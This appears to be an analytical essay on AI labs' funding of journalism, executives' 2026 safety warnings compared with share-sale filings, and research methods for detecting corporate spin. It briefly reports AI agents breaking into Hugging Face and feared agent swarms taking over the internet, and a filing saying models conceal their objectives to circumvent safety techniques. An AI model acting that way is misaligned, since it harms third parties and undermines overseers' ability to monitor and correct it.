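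Manifund's database lists 11 funders of Tarbell, but Coefficient Giving supplied 89 per cent of the money. Formerly called Open Philanthropy, it manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Another 8 per cent came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to Anthropic, so Tarbell's largest donor has some connection to the competition between the labs.

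Tofel worries less about rich individuals than about companies, because he expects the many people who have made money from AI to fund journalism for a variety of reasons. That reasoning doesn't apply to Tarbell while one donor provides nearly 90% of its money.

Tarbell says it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and selects fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their ideology. Coefficient Giving says it has no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the fellows answer to the outlets' own editors. This gives the fellows better protection than TBPN's hosts have, because Tarbell does not own the outlets and can't replace their editors.

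The firewall doesn't stop Tarbell from choosing the subject, because Tarbell pays only for coverage of AI. A donor who thinks AI is the most important story in the world can therefore get more of it into the news without influencing what any article says. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. Tarbell's money goes more directly to coverage of the disputed subject than most of OpenAI's, which pays for software and for local reporters who may seldom write about AI.

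The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found a few positive stories, but AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres. These are ordinary subjects for AI reporters, and several matter more to critics who think the safety movement worries too much about extinction than to the movement itself. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so its review can't show that the funding changed their coverage.

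### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

A Tarbell fellow wrote *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), which NBC News published in October. OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, in connection with its legal battle with Elon Musk, and the non-profits described the demands as intimidation. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, is also a Tarbell donor.

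OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, the company objected to who had paid the reporter but not to the reporting itself. NBC then added a note about the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said it was "telling" that the company had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

Both had a point. OpenAI gave no reason to think the article was wrong, and the institute's $150,000 is less than 1 per cent of what Tarbell has received. But a reader would reasonably want to know that a group in the story had helped pay the reporter, and NBC should have said so from the start. Tofel's rule about looking past the intermediary requires that disclosure, just as it requires a newsroom that credits Lenfest to name OpenAI too.

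Tani concluded that editors should think carefully before accepting reporters from an organisation with an ideological point of view, though he credited the fellows with scoops, some critical of Anthropic. His outlet, Semafor, had taken a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

### Machine Gods

In October 2026, Tarbell announced that it would also directly fund newsrooms and media ventures. It aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). The first grant, of $480,000, went to Machine Gods, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with the public broadcaster NPR. Tarbell is also giving NPR $250,000 for a desk that covers how AI intersects with politics, money and power, according to *AI nonprofit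 will spend $10 million on journalism*, Editor & Publisher's reprint of Semafor's report.

The hosts' outlook suits the funder. *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) promises to take warnings of catastrophe seriously because the people who issue them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". The hosts place themselves between sceptics, who doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to speed AI up. They suggest that both camps' views partly reflect self-interest. Someone at OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz might place the safety movement at one of the extremes and ask whether self-interest shapes its views too.

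None of this shows that the grant influenced them. They say they took the same approach on their previous show, Hard Fork, and Tarbell may have chosen them because it already liked their work. They also promise to cover what could go right, and criticise journalism that offers only panic. For their second episode, they invited two of the safety researchers OpenAI had just fired, whom almost any programme about AI would have wanted as guests. But a listener who hears former employees criticise OpenAI should know that Tarbell helped pay for the show and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

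## Public warnings before the 2026 elections and share sales

Reporters cover almost everything Dario Amodei and Sam Altman publish about the dangers of AI, so the two men don't have to fund newsrooms to get their views into the news. They published a good deal between June and December 2026, while their companies released stronger models and prepared to sell shares, and Americans elected a Congress that might regulate AI companies. An essay under a chief executive's own name is unusually transparent because readers know who is speaking and which company he runs, but they can't as easily tell whether he would say the same thing if it were against his interests.

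### June to December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Company events nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic asks for a way to slow or pause AI development | Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares on 1 June |
| 8 June | Altman argues against leaving AI in the hands of a few | OpenAI announced its own confidential filing |
| 10 June | Amodei calls for compulsory testing and help for displaced workers | Both companies released new flagship models in the same fortnight |
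| 28 July | Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist sign a staff letter on slowing AI | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress and Altman agrees; Altman addresses the UN Security Council | Altman ruled out an OpenAI share sale in 2026 |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes five principles for legislation; OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and begun trading on 19 November |
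| 4 December | Anthropic replies to OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's shares had traded for about two weeks |

Jack Clark and Marina Favaro warned in Anthropic's 4 June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, that AI might soon design its own successors, and they wanted labs and governments to have a shared way to slow or briefly pause development (Quartz, 2026). Four days later, Altman posted a long statement alongside the news of OpenAI's IPO filing (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous" (The Executive Brief, *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*).

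Amodei made the most detailed proposals that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted governments to regulate the most advanced models somewhat as they regulate aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or withdraw it after release. Amodei, whose company was in open conflict with the administration, also asked for protection against political favouritism in the use of that power.

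On jobs, he proposed better official statistics, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance. Under wage insurance, a worker who lost a $70,000 job and took one at $50,000 would receive the $20,000 difference, at least for a time. He suggested raising the capital gains tax as another way to fund the basic income that governments might one day have to pay. The people he thanked for comments on the essay included Brad Carson, who helps lead the campaign group that Anthropic funds.

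In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) found it notable that within two weeks both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed to go public.

The warnings grew stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the letter of 28 July, staff asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures.

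In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk had backed his call to slow down by 13 September, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

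Later that month, Altman addressed a UN Security Council session on AI. In an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, analysts and former government evaluators said both companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

The November statements came after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which they would take over in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that this improved the prospects for AI laws that had stalled under the Republicans. On 30 November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of development. He also announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model.

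Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

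Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Pachocki suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Labs could then make models much more capable without the gains showing up in perplexity. The exchange was more useful than most of the year's warnings because other researchers can check whether Kaplan is right.

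### Sincerity, advertising and favourable rules

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that Amodei and Altman believe them. Skeptics usually suspect the companies of advertising their products or seeking rules that suit them.

The best evidence of sincerity at Anthropic comes from its staff. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that a researcher resigned in early September and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. The State of AI reports that Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A marketing department would be unlikely to choose to admit the lack of a plan weeks before a share sale. Amodei has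 worked on the risks of AI since 2016, five years before he had a company to promote.

Altman's record is less steady. He asked Congress to license AI companies, then ran a company that fought state regulation, and now wants limits again. According to Axios, he was a leading proponent of accelerating AI until the Hugging Face breach rattled him. He may well have sincerely changed his mind after his own company's agents carried out an attack, but the attack also gave the company a strong reason to look responsible.

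The argument that danger helps sell AI rests on the fact that the same ability can be both useful and frightening. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can also repair it, so the bank's technology chief could learn from a warning about the model that it might be useful. When Amodei wanted to show in June how powerful and risky AI had become, his main example was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". An investor could see that as good news. Quartz had made a similar point about his January essay, which mentions a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times and which Quartz thought read partly as a positioning statement.

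Customers may pay more for software that could break into anything, but they are unlikely to pay more for software that attacks targets nobody chose. Amodei's September essay was mostly about this kind of disobedience. His main example was OpenAI's accident, which made a competitor look bad, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

Talk of danger can also backfire, because a company that calls its product a strategic weapon gives officials a reason to control who may buy it. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. No evidence shows that Anthropic's warnings caused the order.

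The suspicion about rules is easier to support from the proposals. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows by the same amount, the leading company keeps its lead. Scott (2026) added in *Big Tech's Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that government-backed management of the most advanced AI could make the few companies that build it indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Officials would need the labs' models, data and staff to know what to regulate.

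Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic too, and a threshold based on computing power would exempt small developers. A company that sincerely feared a race would also ask for rules that bind everyone, because slowing down alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic's desire for its rivals to slow down as well is therefore equally consistent with fear and with self-interest.

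All three explanations can be true of one person. A chief executive may believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, notice that saying so impresses customers, and favour the safety law that costs his company least. Even if he is honest, his interests may affect which remedies seem reasonable to him.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland, who shares many of Amodei's fears but does not run a lab, would resume research, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed. He expects many years of slower progress to be necessary, while Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly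 reduce the risk. They may differ simply because they judge China and the technical problem differently, but agreeing with Lifland would also require Anthropic to stop its research.

The dates also don't show whether the companies were sincere. If they had warned only to influence the election or raise the price of Anthropic's shares, they would have had little reason to publish their most concrete proposals on 30 November, after the election and the share sale. That date better suits an attempt to influence the new Congress, and a sincere campaigner would have chosen it too.

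### How much a warning proves

A hypothetical example shows why a costly signal, one too expensive for someone who doesn't mean it, is more believable than a cheap warning. In the example, half of 200 AI companies sincerely fear their technology and would give up profit to make it safer, while the rest would not. A company picked at random has a 50% chance of being sincere.

| Invented example | Sincere companies that do it | Other companies that do it | Chance that a company doing it is sincere |
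|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a warning | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 140, or 57% |
| Taking a costly step | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 of 90, or 89% |

A public warning is very weak evidence that a company is sincere, because most insincere companies publish one too. An essay takes little effort to write and wins them attention, and perhaps customers. The costly step is much stronger evidence because few insincere companies would take it.

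The result depends on the ratio of sincere companies to others among those that take the costly step, not on how many take it. If only 24 sincere companies and three others took it, the chance that a company taking it was sincere would still be 89 per cent. Silence is also weak evidence, because a third of the companies that publish no warning (20 of 60) are sincere.

Repeated warnings add little evidence that a company is sincere, because a company that gains from its first warning will probably gain from later ones too. If each warning were independent evidence, five would raise the chance of sincerity to 81 per cent. Amodei's November essay is better evidence than his June essay only to the extent that it reports something Anthropic did.

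### Which acts were costly

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came before the June essays. It rejected Pentagon terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will lose business over a principle. It is much weaker evidence of what its leaders think about extinction, because the dispute was about what governments may do with AI.

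The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is more directly relevant to his warnings. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

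But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could otherwise have started in November. A shortage of chips or an unfinished data set would also have postponed training, and the company could have described that delay in the same words. Embedded evaluators might be able to check. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters reporting cited in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is thin evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders expected the delay to cost them much. The company had sold its new shares 11 days before it disclosed the delay, so the news could not have lowered the price it received.

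*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company acting alone has reason to choose a shorter wait, but its staff may need nearly two weeks to prepare the model for research anyway.

Admitting embedded evaluators could hurt a company more, because their job includes reporting incidents and checking whether the company keeps its commitments. How much it hurts depends on what they find and how much of it they are allowed to publish.

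OpenAI has made fewer sacrifices. It paused training after the Hugging Face breach, but a company unconcerned about extinction might also stop work after its software had attacked another company. Altman also decided not to take OpenAI public in 2026, saying that it would come at an "ill-advised moment" given what safety required, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. In June, however, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that he was considering the same delay to hold out for a higher valuation. He may have had both reasons, but a company waiting for a better price would have done the same. OpenAI's promise never to build superintelligence at the expense of human control requires no sacrifice until the company believes it has to choose between them.

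Amodei's proposed increase in the capital gains tax would likewise fall on him and his employees, who became very rich on paper in November, but they would pay nothing more unless Congress passed it.

His own account of Anthropic's strategy complicates all of these judgements. In the November essay, he describes a "race to the top" in which responsible practices attract recruits, and rivals copy them to compete. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over. If he is right, good conduct brings a company some benefit of its own. This helps safety, because even cynical companies will then behave better, but it also makes a company's behaviour weaker evidence of what it believes.

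### What the companies tell investors

A company's officers and directors sign its share-sale filing, so a misleading statement there carries far more legal risk than one in an essay. The State of AI argued in the autumn that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss for five years, because doing so set it apart from competitors, but that discussing it in a signed document would be different.

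In its S-1, Anthropic acknowledges that concern about catastrophe exists even "within our organization". It warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that a disaster might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The insurance warning is unusually concrete for this debate, because insurers can estimate their own capacity.

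The filing is vaguer than Amodei about likelihood and timing. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, and in September he gave a timeframe of six to 12 months for the internet takeover he feared. The risk factors that Nolan quotes use "could" or "may" and give no odds or dates, wording that lawyers prefer because it is hard to prove false.

Elsewhere, the filing is more worrying than the essays. Amodei told the public in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Both Lifland and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to this optimism, and Mowshowitz thought Amodei had asserted it without arguing for it. A month earlier, Anthropic had told investors that its models were getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their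 alignment "may decline as a result". It also said that Claude increasingly performs the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Amodei's claim is conditional, so it doesn't contradict the filing, but someone who read only the essay would be more reassured.

The filing's mention of extinction doesn't show that Anthropic's directors believe in the risk, since lawyers have reason to list every possible one. After years of public warnings from the chief executive and his staff, leaving it out would have been reckless. Because the essays were part of the reason to include it, the essays and the filing are not independent evidence of the same belief.

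Other companies also list risks at length. In Mills's comparison, the risk section in the quantum computing company Quantinuum's filing ran to 50,400 words, over 70 per cent of the length of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's contracts may be better evidence of its plans than its risk factors are. Amodei says the industry must slow down, while Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. It could use much of that to serve customers instead of training stronger models, and safety research needs computing power too. But Anthropic will find it easier to pay for those commitments if AI keeps improving and customers keep buying more of it.

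OpenAI's draft filing is still confidential, so no such comparison is possible for it. If the company goes ahead with a share sale, it will have to tell investors how a limit on superintelligence would affect its revenue, or explain why it expects no effect.

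## How researchers test whether a company is informing or promoting

Comparing Amodei's essays with his company's share-sale filing is a small, informal version of a method that two historians of science used to study an oil company. Their study is a useful model for research on AI labs because it doesn't require guessing what executives privately believed.

### Comparing what a company tells different audiences

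In 2015, journalists reported that Exxon had long known about the risks of climate change while denying them in public. The company called the allegations "deliberately cherry-picked" and invited people to read the documents for themselves. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes did so, as they recalled in Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*.

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents. These were internal papers, scientific publications and "advertorials", columns that the company paid to run in the New York Times in the style of an editorial. The researchers recorded each document's position on climate change, then compared the positions by type of document. About 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change is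 real and human-caused. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, and 81 per cent expressed doubt.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)* found a similar gap in how the company discussed financial risk. It reports that 24 documents discussed stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that could lose their value if the world stopped burning fossil fuels. None of the advertorials mentioned them.

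The method compares a company's public statements with the work of its own scientists. A critic only has to show that the company told newspaper readers something different from what it told specialists, without proving that the advertorials were wrong about the climate. The study also found that ExxonMobil's scientists had contributed to climate science. So a company can do honest research and mislead the public at the same time, and good papers from an AI lab's economists don't guarantee that its advertisements are accurate.

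ExxonMobil challenged the study in the same journal, objecting among other things that the researchers had pooled documents from Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Mobil had run most of the early advertorials, while Exxon had done most of the science. The objection was serious because a difference between two companies does not show that either contradicted itself. The journal received the researchers' *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) in March 2018 but did not publish it until October 2020. Later that month, *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) added more documents and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

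The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that had publicly condemned ExxonMobil, helped pay for the original study. That is a reason to check the coding carefully, which anyone can do because the documents are available.

A comparison like this can show that a discrepancy exists, but not who decided on it or how many newspaper readers changed their minds. It also depends on which internal documents become public, and those may not be typical.

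Timing also makes AI labs' documents harder to compare. Climate science changed slowly enough that researchers could compare a paper and an advertorial from the same decade. Google's two accounts of how much AI was helping its research appeared less than seven weeks apart, and something might have changed even in that time. Researchers would have to compare documents from the same few weeks that answer the same question, such as how many jobs the company expects its products to replace. They would also need internal documents, which mostly reach the public through lawsuits and leaks.

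### Interviews and counts of sources

Some influence leaves few documents, so researchers ask people who have seen it. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving an industry at the public's expense. They then counted how many experts mentioned each way companies could cause it.

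| Route to influence | Experts who raised it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems officials work on |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for instance through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials get to know |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious firms |
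| Media capture | 7 | Influencing what the press reports |

Nearly all of the experts raised agenda-setting, which fits Google's forum and Anthropic's research fund.

The counts show which methods experts mentioned in interviews, not how often companies use them or how well they work. Only two more experts mentioned information management than media capture, so a slightly different group could have reversed their order. People who work on policy also deal more with lobbyists than with newsrooms, which may explain why media capture came last. The interviews took place well before OpenAI bought TBPN, and the same experts might answer differently now.

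Written records can correct for some of this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which cites the interview study, examines how evidence reaches regulators through public comments. A comment has an author and a date, and anyone can look up the evidence it cites. A private dinner with a senator leaves no such record, so interviews and comment analysis cover different parts of the problem.

Researchers can count who appears in press coverage. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 British news articles about AI for *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018). Nearly 60 per cent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the people and organisations cited as sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, so the proportions may be quite different today.

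Counting sources this way can also mislead. An investigative article about OpenAI will quote the company, perhaps several times, and so will an article that copies its press release. The categories have also become harder to apply. David Autor is an MIT professor with a Google fellowship, and a Tarbell fellow at NBC is a journalist whose pay comes partly from donors worried about AI. A new study would need to record where each source works, who funds them, and whether the article challenged what they said.

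### Comparing company-funded with independent studies

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a company pays for research about its own product. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies funded by others. They wrote the review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence.

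The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* reports that studies funded by a treatment's manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than independent studies to find that the treatment worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-funded studies would. The review found no clear difference in what the studies reported about harms.

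A second comparison checked whether each study's conclusions matched its results. Across six papers, they matched 83 per cent as often in industry-funded studies as in others. The margin of error ran from 70 to 98 per cent, so the true gap could be large or close to zero. Still, this suggests that readers should look at a study's results before its summary, where a sponsor's preferred wording helps the sponsor most.

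Standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments, did not explain the sponsors' advantage. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several ways a sponsor could influence a study, including the choice of question, design, analysis and selective reporting of good results. A referee who reads only the finished paper can miss most of these. For example, a manufacturer can run a flawless trial of its drug against a weak competitor. Similarly, an AI company could compare office workers who use its chatbot with workers who have no software, when their employer is actually choosing between two chatbots.

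An AI lab has the same kind of reason as a drug company to prefer one answer, so its research warrants similar suspicion. But it would be wrong to apply the 27 per cent figure to AI labs, because the size of the effect depends on conditions that differ between the two fields. Drug researchers have asked similar questions in thousands of trials, and US regulators see results that never reach a journal. Economists have far fewer studies of AI and work, and these measure different outcomes with different models. Company economists also have data nobody else has, such as transcripts, so a difference between their results and a university's might come from the data rather than the funding.

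A favourable result is also harder to define, because evidence that AI replaces staff can both help and hurt a lab. Researchers could score each study separately on whether its result would help sales and whether it would weaken the case for regulation. If company studies reported few results that hurt sales but many that strengthened the case for regulation, that would suggest marketing was the stronger influence.

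Studies in the comparison group, which no AI company funded, may still have received money from Coefficient Giving or another donor with views about AI. Grouping those studies separately would show whether fear of AI biases research as much as the wish to sell AI does.

### Whether audiences notice who is paying

Readers often don't see the labels on sponsored material, although people who want companies to label it usually assume they will. In an experiment with a representative sample of 800 US adults, fewer than one in ten recognised a sponsored news article as advertising.

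In another experiment, with 343 participants, a prominent label or the sponsor's logo made people more likely to recognise the article as an advertisement. But the logo also led some people to mistake the label for a separate advertisement. Those who recognised the article as advertising thought less of its quality and of the sponsor, and were less inclined to share it.

Reviews of many studies agree with these results. *Informing Consumers about “Hidden” Advertising* (2016) reviewed 21 studies and found that people seldom notice disclosures. Those who do start to think about how someone is trying to persuade them, though they may also remember the brand better. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined the results of 61 papers and found that disclosure made people more likely to recognise and resist sponsored content. It also made the content less credible and lowered people's opinion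 of the brand and the source.

Together, these findings suggest that a label can strongly affect the people who notice it while barely changing the average response of the whole audience. If a label lowers agreement with a message by 20 percentage points among viewers who notice it, but only one in ten does, average agreement falls by two points. A company may therefore lose little influence over its audience by labeling its posts.

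The wording of an advertising label matters as well as its visibility. The creators whom Build American AI paid to praise American AI labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the payer. *Empty Transparency?*, in its discussion of labels on political advertising, explains that under the EU's Digital Services Act people should also be able to learn on whose behalf an advertisement appears. With only an "ad" label, viewers can tell that somebody wants something from them, but the label doesn't help them work out what.

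Researchers could test how disclosing a video's sponsor changes its effect by showing the same video to four groups chosen at random. One group would see no label and another the word "ad". A third would see the name Build American AI, and the fourth would also learn that the organization's affiliated super PAC gets much of its money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president. A fifth group would see no video and serve as the baseline. The researchers would ask everyone about AI regulation right away and again a month later, since people may remember the video's point about China long after they forget who paid for it.

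Even this experiment would not reproduce how people come across such videos on Instagram. Participants watch the video because researchers ask them to, while a follower may scroll past it or see six similar ones in a week from people she likes. Most of the existing evidence is also about products. A person who resists a paid recommendation for shampoo may be easier to persuade about export controls, a subject she has no direct experience with.

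Disclosure also lowers trust in accurate material. That complicates Tofel's advice that newsrooms should tell readers when an AI company paid for a tool or a reporter. Readers who notice a line about OpenAI's funding may trust a good article less, which gives the newsroom a reason to put the line where few people will look. This is an argument for an industry-wide rule, so that editors who disclose prominently aren't at a disadvantage.

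### Checking public reports against private records

In 2026, METR was able to read the private version of a company's report within months of the public one. The researchers who studied ExxonMobil did not get similar access until decades later.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

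The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models at the time was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

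The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's own doubt about whether the figure was really below two. One innocent explanation is that public summaries usually give the central estimate and drop the qualifications. It isn't clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred, because a figure below two avoided a threshold, while a figure above it would have impressed investors a few months before the share sale. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had, because of what it expected from future models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

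METR's wider assessment took more than 11 weeks. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, benchmarks and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

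Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The margin of error was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

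In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra reasons that better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of researchers' effective time, so doubling it requires four times as much of their time and tripling it requires nine. Researchers need still more time as the easy discoveries run out, and Cotra guesses the total is about ten times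 as much.

A company could advertise that AI makes its staff 12 times faster, tell a regulator that its models are improving twice as fast, and be accurate both times. Anyone comparing what the company tells different audiences would have to check what each number measures before accusing it of inconsistency.

### What redaction leaves for readers

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also called the details commercially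 sensitive.

Both reasons may be genuine, and here both favor deletion. A recipe for faster AI research is very valuable to a rival, and if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the recipe is dangerous too. Readers can't tell which reason led to any particular deletion.

This kind of redaction is less misleading than publishing studies selectively, because METR was free to say that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

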